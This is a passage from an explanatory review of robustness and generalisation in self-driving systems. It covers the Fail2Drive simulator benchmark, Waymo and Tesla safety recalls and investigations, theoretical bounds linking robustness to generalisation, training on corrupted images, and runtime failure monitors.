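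These models appear to have learned shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 construction sites, each with a sign and a blocked lane, and the recorded driver changes lanes every time. A model could learn to change lanes when something blocks its path or when it detects the sign. Both rules match all 1,000 recordings, so the loss doesn't favour the right one. Both also give the same result on a test set of standard construction sites. They differ only when a site has no sign or a sign appears without a blocked lane.

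PlanT 2.0 is the clearest case because it both failed to change lanes when the cones were missing and swerved when a construction site beside the road left its lane free. It also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line, where CARLA's construction sites would have a cone. The result for TransFuser++ is less convincing because the model handled even the standard construction sites badly. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that it had memorised the lidar pattern of a standard site, since the camera-only SimLingo's performance dropped less. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lidar.

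Other scenarios suggest similar habits. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the self-driving car's right of way at a junction. When an ordinary car did so, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often. SimLingo also collided in 87% of runs in which a small group of pedestrians walked along its lane. It slowed down, but its generated explanation often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

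### When the object positions are correct

PlanT 2.0 helps test whether these failures come only from trouble perceiving unusual objects on the road, such as a hay bale or a crocodile. It is a learned planner without cameras or lidar. The simulator gives it the true positions of the objects around it, so any mistakes it makes can't come from missing a truck in glare or taking a photograph for a real object.

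PlanT 2.0 had the best combined score of the seven models on the familiar routes, at 86.4, but also the largest relative drop, falling 25.0% to 64.8 on the altered routes. TransFuser++, which had to find the objects itself, scored 67.5 there. At the blocked road, PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score, more than any of the other three. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the planner had learned the exact sizes and positions of the obstacles in its training scenarios, a problem that better perception would not have fixed.

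This doesn't show how much of the other models' losses came from planning. Perception clearly failed in some runs. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. They often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. TransFuser++ also drew no box around some large obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data.

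Perception errors did not always lead to driving errors, however. When the testers parked a car at an unusual angle, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted the standard angle from CARLA's training scenarios, but TransFuser++ sometimes drove around the car safely. A test of the detector alone would have counted the wrong angle as an error, yet recorded no error at the blocked road, where TransFuser++ drew a correct box around the vehicle and then hit it.

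Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a hand-written driving program that receives the true state of the simulation. It succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the altered ones, which shows that nearly all of the routes are solvable. The team had extended the program specifically to handle the new scenarios, so these results do not prove that hand-written rules generalise better than learned models.

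### How far the simulator results reach

CARLA's streets look only roughly like real ones, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary but not sufficient step towards robustness on real roads. Even "necessary" seems too strong, because a model trained on real recordings might fail in CARLA's unfamiliar rendered streets and still drive well on real roads. The benchmark is better evidence of how this kind of training can go wrong than of how often real cars fail.

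The results for single scenarios also rest on few examples. The 100 pairs are split into 17 classes, so each class has about six, and a particular variant, such as a construction site without its sign, has even fewer. A fall from 100 to zero is hard to attribute to chance, but the size of a smaller drop could change if different routes were chosen. The benchmark's rules forbid training on its scenarios but allow general pretraining on web data, so a model may have learned about zebras from that data.

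Bench2Drive, an earlier benchmark that also uses short closed-loop routes in CARLA, tests models on familiar scenario types. Gerstenecker and colleagues list its driving scores beside their own.

| Model | Bench2Drive | Fail2Drive, familiar routes | Fail2Drive, altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 82.6 | 71.7 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 83.3 | 75.4 |
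| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 73.3 |

HiP-AD scores highest of the three sensor-based models on Bench2Drive and lowest on Fail2Drive's altered routes, a drop of almost 20 points. Most of that drop already appears on Fail2Drive's familiar routes, which contain only standard scenarios, and may be due to the different roads. HiP-AD loses a further 7.0 points on the altered routes, the smallest such loss in the table, so its last place does not show that it copes worst with new situations. Without the paired familiar routes, a reader would have attributed the whole drop to the new scenarios.

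### Recall reports as evidence

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and remedy it. A recall of driverless cars often means a software update that the operator installs remotely. The defect report is the manufacturer's own account of what went wrong. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, gave no cause in the field provided for it in any of the five recall reports discussed below. The available information about the failing component comes from each report's description of the defect and chronology.

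These reports also contain no failure rates, because they describe failures and not the many trips without one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, Waymo's own comparison, based on 170 million driverless miles, found its cars 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Every failure described below could have happened even if that figure is correct.

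### A towed pickup and a flooded road

In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

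Waymo's description of the defect points to the prediction module, which may have wrongly forecast the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the vehicle pulling it. Pickups and tow trucks are familiar, but this arrangement was highly unusual, so the case looks like poor generalisation to a rare situation. Another car with the same type of system hit the same pickup, which suggests that the error was systematic. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, which may be true across all its driving, but this one led to two crashes.

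Waymo does not say in the report whether the prediction module received the pickup's correct position and heading. If the perception module had drawn the pickup's bounding box at the wrong angle, the forecast would have been wrong for a different reason. Waymo also does not say whether its training data included towed vehicles, or whether the update added data or a rule.

In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might detect water that could be too deep to cross and slow down but not stop. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, in San Antonio during severe weather, according to the Los Angeles Times. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

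The car detected the water, so it would have passed a test that measured only detection. It failed at a later step, as TransFuser++ did when it detected the vehicle at the blocked road but drove on. The report doesn't establish which step failed. The perception module may have underestimated the depth, which is hard to judge from the surface, or the planner may have received a correct warning and given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road. The report also doesn't show whether the training data lacked floods or whether a learned model decided to continue.

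On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. This made the cars less likely to encounter a flood but did not improve the system's ability to handle one. When Waymo submitted the report in May 2026, it was still developing the final remedy.

### School buses, before and after the fix

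American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat stopped for one in Georgia. According to NHTSA (2025), the car then steered around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing the extended stop arm and coming close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

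Waymo's December recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why a Waymo car might move off while waiting for a school bus. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then moved off to clear the path.

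If this explanation is right, the cars failed because their software had changed, although from the outside this resembles a failure on an unseen scene. The new prediction method supplied different forecasts to an older part of the software, which then responded in a way the company hadn't intended. The cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so perception was not the main problem, and a school bus was not an unfamiliar object. A test on school buses before August would have been out of date by September. Waymo does not explain why its checks before release missed the behaviour.

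Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a software correction in all affected vehicles, meant to stop them from prioritising clearing a path over waiting. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company believed that its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo had reported updating the software.

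More incidents followed in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own inquiry in Austin. It examined incidents including those on 12 and 14 January, and had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its account.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and to identify why incidents continued after it. NHTSA states that most of the incidents reported during its investigation occurred after Waymo completed the fix on 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. It also quotes Waymo's reply that its cars had received no citations since March 2026.

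The later incidents show that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty behaviour first appeared on 22 September 2025, only eight weeks before the fix was complete, so reports had much less time to accumulate before the fix than after it. If there were 10 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the following 50, three-quarters would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by about half. NHTSA's summary doesn't give the number of encounters with school buses or the distance driven. Public attention may also have led schools to report a larger share of incidents. Waymo's figure would leave out any illegal passes that did not lead to a citation.

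Waymo's detailed explanation covers only the events before the fix, so the component behind the later incidents is unknown. The same conflict between waiting and clearing a path may have persisted in conditions that the update didn't cover. A different fault, such as missing a stop arm or misjudging when the bus had finished loading, could also have produced the same visible result.

### Construction zones, chains and gates

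In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day. The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures including better recognition of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

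The Phoenix failures resemble the case of CARLA's missing warning sign but may not have the same cause. Fail2Drive removed one cue and the behaviour changed, which is good evidence of a shortcut. In Phoenix, the signs were present and the cars failed to recognise them. Nobody has published a comparison using the same ramp with a different sign, so there is no way to tell whether the cars relied on a particular layout, missed the sign for some other reason or lacked suitable training data.

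Waymo attributes the Bay Area failures to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception error or an error in combining what perception found. Giving the wrong hazard priority would be a planning error, which could happen even if the system detected every cone correctly. The two explanations call for different tests. More labelled images of construction zones would help with the perception error but might do nothing for the planning error. Waymo had not yet deployed its remedy when it filed the report.

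An earlier recall provides even less information. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers by cars running software from before November 2024. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the collisions caused no injuries. A chain across a driveway is thin and returns few lidar points, so a detector could easily miss it. It is equally possible that the detector found the chains but the planner treated them as passable. The published cause is "not reported", so the recall shows that the cars handled a type of barrier badly but not why.

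### Tesla cars in glare, fog and dust

The Tesla investigation is the road case closest to a robustness test because it concerns ordinary traffic seen through a degraded view. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that requires a human to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It added software meant to detect when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver.

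In October 2024, NHTSA began to examine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in which glare, fog, dust or similar conditions had reduced visibility. Its closing summary of that phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the impaired visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage of an investigation.

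The record suggests that the perception software lost or missed a vehicle ahead and that, separately, the software meant to detect poor visibility did not raise an alarm in time. The human driver then had little or no chance to compensate. Tesla has since developed an update to the warning software that, by its own analysis, might have affected the outcome of three of the nine crashes.

It is less clear how far this was a failure of robustness in the strict sense. It seems likely that the system would have detected the vehicle in clear conditions, but the crash records contain no matching approach to confirm this. The images may also have held too little information for any camera-based model to detect the vehicle, as in the thickest fog.

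In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing evidence. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which kinds of poor visibility it cannot recognise, and how long it takes to alert the driver after recognising a problem. NHTSA also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

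The investigation was still open in October 2026 and covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). That month, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed that it was active. Nothing published so far establishes that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

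## Does improving one property improve the other?

Training a detector to cope with glare and fog may not improve its performance in a new city. Mathematical results link robustness to generalisation, but they rest on assumptions that often fail in real traffic. In driving experiments, robustness to some disturbances has carried over to others, but this does not show that a model will cope with new streets or objects.

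### How robustness limits the generalisation gap

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved that a model whose loss varies little between similar inputs has a limited generalisation gap. They divide all possible pairs of image and right answer into *K* cells. One cell might contain stop signs seen from about 30 metres in daylight, and another might contain empty verges in the same light. In every cell with training images, they compare the model's loss on those images with its loss on anything else in the cell. If the largest difference is *v*, the highest possible loss is *M* and there are *n* training images, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*

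generalisation gap ≤ *v* + *M* × √((2*K* ln 2 + 2 ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*)

The proof splits the gap into two parts. Within a cell, the loss on new images differs from the loss on training images by at most *v*. The training set may also contain too many images from some cells and too few from others, such as 3% stop signs when the true share is 4%. The second term limits the total effect of these mismatches, and it shrinks as *n* grows because a larger random sample matches the true shares more closely.

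With a million training images, 1,000 cells, a maximum loss of 1 and *δ* = 5%, the second term is 0.037. If *v* is 0.02, the error in use is at most 5.7 percentage points above the training error. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) gives the overall scaling as *v* + √(*K*/*n*), so finer cells need more data. This makes the bound hard to use for camera images. Even if each brightness value in a high-definition frame is reduced to "dark" or "bright", there are 2 to the power of 6.2 million cells, and with a million training images the second term exceeds 1 at a million cells. With only 1,000 cells, each would contain very different images, and *v* could be close to 1.

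The bound also covers only the gap, not the error itself. A detector that reports an empty road for every image has the same loss throughout each cell, so *v* is zero, but it misses every pedestrian. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model can generalise well even if the algorithm that trained it is not robust in this sense. Xu and Mannor prove that robustness is necessary for generalisation, but only under a weaker definition of robustness.

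### A stop sign covered in snow

Xu and Mannor's bound assumes that the training images and the images met in use are independent draws from the same distribution. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, extended it to a shifted distribution:

error in the new conditions ≤ training error + *M* × *d* + 2*v* + sampling term

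The value of *d* is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between a cell's share of the training images and its share of a sample from the new conditions. If light haze changes stop-sign images so little that they all stay in their cells, *d* is zero and a small *v* is enough to keep the error low.

Snow-covered signs are different because they can fall into cells without any training images. If 10% of winter images fall into such cells, those cells contribute 0.1 to *d* and the cells that lose images contribute at least another 0.1, so the bound rises by at least 20 percentage points. The definition of *v* doesn't limit the loss in cells without training images, so a model can be as robust as the theorem requires and still miss every snow-covered stop sign.

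Nobody can measure *v* directly for conditions without data, so Zou and colleagues relate it to sharpness, which they can calculate from training data alone. Sharpness is roughly how steeply the training loss rises when the model's weights change a little. Their proof covers a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and never trained, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a real detector.

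The extended bound suggests that training methods might differ in which term they reduce. Recordings from new places reduce *d* because they fill empty cells. Training that keeps the output steady under small changes reduces *v*. A method that does only one of these leaves the other term unchanged.

### Can robustness cost accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a case in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust to adversarial perturbations. A stop sign can illustrate their abstract example. Suppose the octagonal outline gives the right answer in 95% of images, because branches or other signs make it misleading in the rest. Suppose also that thousands of faint cues in the pixels are each barely better than a guess, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training favours a classifier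 that uses the faint cues. An attacker who can change each pixel only slightly can't alter the outline, but can shift all the faint cues enough to make their average wrong.

In this setting, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean images has at most 19% accuracy under attack. The outline is misleading in 5% of clean images, and a classifier that makes at most 1% errors overall must get at least four-fifths of those images right by following the faint cues instead. The attack makes the other 95% of images look like that 5%, with the faint cues contradicting the outline. The classifier again follows the faint cues, but the outline is correct in these images, so the classifier is right on at most a fifth of them. A classifier that used only the outline would score 95% with or without the attack. More data would not remove the trade-off.

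Early measurements seemed to show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that more accurate ones tended to fail under smaller perturbations. One explanation it gives is that telling similar classes apart, such as breeds of dog, requires sensitivity to small differences, which an attacker can exploit.

Adversarial training, the usual defence, searches at each training step for the most harmful small change to each image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. It is meant to improve robustness, and its effect on generalisation within the training distribution depends on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it could raise accuracy on clean images when there were few training images, especially for handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were many. The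 altered images work as extra examples when data is scarce, but when it is plentiful the model stops using faint cues that would have helped it on clean images.

### Well-separated classes and a faint pedestrian

A classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that if images of different classes always differ by at least 2*r*, some classifier is right on every image and on every version of it changed by less than *r*. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible example, and a change smaller than *r* can't bring an image closer to another class than to its own.

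A check of four image datasets found that, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the classes were further apart than the distance an attack is usually allowed to move an image. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes differed by 0.212 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack limit is 0.031. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues uses an example in which faint cues overlap between classes, so it doesn't apply to these datasets.

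Real training methods still fell well short of this ideal. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs tested with a much smaller attack limit of 0.005. The training method TRADES penalises changes in the network's output near each training image, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean generalisation gap |
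|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 6.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 16.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 11.9 points |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 93.5% | 7.9% | 4.3 points |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 90.3% | 82.3% | 5.9 points |

The robust networks were smoother but had larger generalisation gaps. This is consistent with Xu and Mannor's theorem, which a casual reader might take to imply smaller gaps, because the theorem sets an upper limit on the gap and doesn't predict its size. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the training methods, and dropout did narrow them.

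Whether adversarial training improves average accuracy also depends on how often attacks occur. On Restricted ImageNet, the adversarially trained network has the higher average accuracy once more than about 4% of images are attacked. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 19%. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will mostly encounter regular street signs, so its designer might be tempted to forgo robustness if it lowers accuracy on those signs.

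Their separation result is also much less reassuring when the scene is a pedestrian in fog. In the thickest fog of the earlier example, her dark coat has a brightness of 192 against a background of 200, so the frames with and without her differ by only 8 levels out of 255, about the same as the attack limit for CIFAR-10. A model that kept its answer under every change of up to 8 levels would give the same answer for both frames, so it would either miss her or brake for empty fog. A model with a limit of 2 levels could still tell the frames apart.

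### Ignoring changes that matter

A model is excessively invariant if it ignores changes that should alter its output, such as when it gives the same answer for frames with and without a pedestrian. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks can be too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also too insensitive to relevant ones. Robustness training can make networks even less sensitive to relevant changes. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more likely than classifiers without that training to keep their answer when the right answer had changed.

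*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on handwritten digits. One classifier was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images if no brightness value changed by more than 0.4. The researchers altered digits within that limit until people read them as a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically, but on only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the same answer even when the correct answer had changed.

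A limit on the number of changed pixels can cause the same problem. A distant stop sign might cover only 100 of the two million pixels in a frame, so a model that must keep its answer whenever up to 100 pixels change has to ignore the sign's removal. Tramèr and colleagues show that there is no simple way to fix the distance measure, because a measure that always places images with the same right answer closer together than images with different answers is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

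Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no one had achieved strong robustness to such large changes on any other images. Their results therefore don't show that current driving models have this kind of invariance. They suggest data augmentation, which means training on altered images, as a possible remedy. In the pedestrian example, a team could train on frames in which she gets steadily fainter, all labelled "pedestrian", along with matching frames of empty fog. The model would then learn which small differences to ignore and which to act on.

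### Training on damaged images

Corruption augmentation aims to make models more robust by adding noise, blur, simulated rain and similar damage to training images without changing their labels. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested on a real car whether the benefit extends to disturbances outside the simulation. They made one damaged copy of every training image, choosing the type and severity of damage at random, and trained their camera-based steering network further on the originals and copies. Then they drove the car with the original and retrained networks three times each in several real conditions.

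| Condition | Original network, completed runs | Retrained network, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The retrained network completed all 12 runs in difficult conditions, while the original completed one. It also drove slightly better in normal conditions, with 14% less sideways deviation on average. Much of the simulated damage was crude, which suggests that simulated damage need not look exactly like real rain or mud to help.

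The test took place on the same street as the training recordings, but in a different season. It therefore shows transfer from simulated to real disturbances, but not whether the network would do better on another street. The retrained network also had more training than the original. Training a copy of the original for the same extra time on clean images would have shown how much of the gain came from the damaged images.

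*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* reports an average gain of 4.03 points on corrupted lidar data across twelve combinations of dataset, detector and object class. Its compressed detectors came within 0.74 points of full-size retrained ones, so making a detector smaller need not sacrifice the gain in robustness. These scores do not measure generalisation to a new place.

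### Five disturbances in training, five new ones in the test

*RESBev* tests whether robustness learned on some disturbances carries over to others. The paper's method is an add-on for models that turn camera images into an overhead map. The add-on predicts the current map from the previous map and the car's own motion. It then combines this prediction with the information in the damaged current images that fits it.

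Training used fog, excessive brightness, lost camera frames and two adversarial attacks, FGSM and PGD. The test added snow, darkness, failed cameras, sensor noise and a third attack, C&W. The table gives the percentage overlap between predicted and true vehicle positions, without and with the add-on.

| Model | Clean | Five training disturbances | Five new disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 → 33.3 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 9.2 → 28.8 |
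| SimpleBEV | 55.7 → 55.9 | 15.5 → 32.8 | 16.0 → 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 → 43.1 | 16.1 → 31.6 | 14.0 → 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 → 47.0 | 23.4 → 38.8 | 24.6 → 39.5 |

The gains on the new disturbances are about as large as those on the training disturbances, and clean performance doesn't drop. However, most of the new disturbances are similar to ones used in training. C&W is another search for small, harmful changes, failed cameras resemble lost frames, and snow lowers contrast much as fog does. Sensor noise is the least similar to the training disturbances, and LSS still improved on it from 8.6 to 28.3.

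With the add-on, scores barely change as the disturbance gets worse. As snow gets heavier, LSS falls from 17.7 to 4.8 without the add-on, but only from 28.4 to 28.3 with it. A likely reason is that most of the map comes from memory. The prediction step alone, which doesn't use the current images, gives LSS an average of 26.7 on the training disturbances, compared with 29.0 for the full method.

Memory of earlier frames works well for a car that was already visible, but it can't reveal a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van. *RESBev* acknowledges that its prediction step can't foresee a car suddenly entering the scene, and relies on the current images to detect one. If those images are badly damaged, the method could ignore a faint new object because it doesn't fit the prediction. A separate score for objects in their first few frames would show this failure, which would barely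 affect average overlap because most vehicles are visible for many frames.

Other results are mixed. The score for LSS fell by at most about 2% across 50 consecutive damaged frames, which suggests that the add-on extracts some information from damaged images, since a map based on memory alone would go out of date. But a version that combines cameras and lidar scored slightly higher in fog (71.98) and snow (71.92) than on clean data (71.7). Bad weather is unlikely to have caused the increase, so small differences in those results deserve little weight. All the experiments use nuScenes, and none tests a model on a city or sensor that is new to it.

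### Adding variety to the data

Several methods aim to improve generalisation by training on a wider range of scenes. One is domain randomisation, in which engineers train a model in a simulator and randomly vary textures, lighting, object sizes and camera positions, so that real scenes look like one more variation. This could weaken shortcuts such as the one PlanT 2.0 learned in CARLA, where obstacles had fixed sizes and positions. It helps with robustness mainly if the simulator also varies exposure, blur and sensor noise, which is a form of corruption augmentation.

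Additional real recordings help most when they differ from the existing training data. Extra frames from the same drives barely improved Lilja and colleagues' mapping model on new streets, whereas a few labelled local scenes greatly improved Wang and colleagues' German-trained car detector in California. Neither result shows whether the models became more robust to noise or blur. Higher accuracy on clean images does not guarantee such robustness, since Michaelis and colleagues' more accurate detectors lost as many points under corruption as the less accurate ones.

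Generated scenes can cover situations that are expensive or dangerous to record. They can come from a simulator, from re-rendering recorded drives, or from a simple edit. Wang and colleagues, for example, resized the cars in German data to American dimensions. This corrected a known difference between two datasets, but there is no obvious reason why it should also help against sensor noise. A generator that adds fog or rain could improve both generalisation and robustness, provided it accurately reproduces the effects that matter, such as glare from oncoming headlights.

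### Extra sensors and pretraining

Sensor fusion trains a model on two or more kinds of sensor, so that one can compensate when another fails. It mainly targets robustness. In the *RESBev* experiments, BEVFusion, which uses cameras and lidar, kept 72% of its clean detection score under the five new camera disturbances, while the camera-only BEVFormer kept 54%. The lidar data were undamaged. The two models also differ in other ways, so lidar may not explain the whole difference.

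An extra sensor can also make generalisation harder, because each sensor brings its own differences between training and use. A model trained with cameras and lidar may have to drive in a new city with a different camera lens and a lidar with half as many beams. Fusion helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons and training has included examples with each one missing. If the model has learned to depend on one sensor, the others help little when that one fails.

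Large-scale pretraining trains a network on huge collections of images, often with text, before training it on driving data. It is meant to improve generalisation, but in Fail2Drive, language-model pretraining did not prevent a large drop in performance on altered routes. The evidence on robustness is mixed. In Liao and colleagues' benchmark, motion blur raised collisions far less for the language-based DriveVLM than for UniAD, but DriveVLM was sensitive to errors in its prompt. Pretraining may have helped DriveVLM handle blurred images, but the language model also added a text input that can contain errors.

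### Measuring both on the same model

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, tested an end-to-end planning method in different cities and on degraded images, and report robust performance in both. The method learns a set of reference scenes, each paired with a path that a human driver took. For a new scene, it calculates a path from the references that most resemble it and trains an ordinary planner to agree with that path, so the planner needs no extra computation on the road. This could improve both generalisation and robustness, because a blurred junction and a junction in another city can resemble the same reference scene. It would help less where the right manoeuvre resembles none of the reference paths.

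RoCA also estimates the uncertainty of each path. Yasarla and colleagues want training to give more weight to uncertain cases, which are often rare and dangerous. But their formula divides each path's error by that path's estimated variance, which by itself gives uncertain cases less weight.

Good results in both kinds of test still don't show that one improvement caused the other. To find out, a team needs to apply a single training method and measure four scores before and after. Here is an invented example for a detector trained with simulated glare:

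| Pedestrian recall | Familiar city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% → 90% | 70% → 70% |
| Glare | 60% → 80% | 40% → 56% |

The gain in robustness carries over to the new city, where the detector's recall in glare is now 80% of its recall in clear views, up from 57%. But its recall in clear views there hasn't changed, so the training has not made it better at recognising the new city's pedestrians. A single score averaged over all new-city images would have risen and looked like better generalisation.

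Robustness gains seem most likely to transfer when the new disturbance affects the image much like one used in training and the correct output stays the same. Both conditions held for the mud and glare on the windscreen in Lambertenghi and colleagues' study. Robustness gains can also improve generalisation if the new conditions differ from the training data mainly in image quality, as with the same streets in duller light, but they can't supply knowledge that the training data lack. A detector that has learned to treat deer as background will still miss them after training with noise, and may do so more consistently.

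## Can a vehicle recognise inputs its model cannot handle?

A car whose detector treats deer as background could still avoid the deer if another component flagged the detector's output as unreliable and slowed the car. Runtime monitors are meant to catch such failures by checking, during driving, whether the model's input or output can be trusted. Current monitors flag many strange images but are much worse at predicting when the model is wrong.

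### Score, threshold and response

For every frame, a monitor computes a score and triggers a response if the score exceeds a threshold. It can compute the score from the camera image, the values inside the network (its features) or the network's output. Engineers often set the threshold using recordings of normal driving, for example at the score that only 5% of normal frames exceed. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms.

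AUROC, the usual measure of a score's quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It doesn't depend on the threshold. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Confidence and disagreement

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. However, neural networks are often confident when they are wrong, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. A classifier's last step usually turns raw scores into shares that add up to 100%. If a sofa on the road produces raw scores of 6 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "pedestrian", the classifier reports a car with 98% confidence. Low confidence can reveal a doubtful bounding box, but if the detector misses an object completely, there may be no box and so no score to check.

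An ensemble gives a better estimate of uncertainty. Engineers train several copies of a model from different random starting points, run them all on the same frame and measure how much their outputs vary. If five steering networks output 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees, the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees. If they output −8, 1, 12, 4 and −3 degrees on a snowy road, it is 6.7 degrees and the monitor raises an alarm. Monte Carlo dropout is similar but runs one network many times with different units switched off at random.

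*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested ensembles and dropout on 265 failures of a simulated lane-keeping car. An ensemble of five networks predicted 94% of the failures one to three seconds ahead, and 78% of its alarms were correct. The best dropout version predicted 92%, but only 37% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would be much lower on real roads, where failures are rarer than in the test.

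Ensembles fail to flag an unfamiliar input when all their members make the same mistake on it. Five detectors trained on the same city images would probably all miss a deer, and their agreement would look like certainty.

### Distance from the training data

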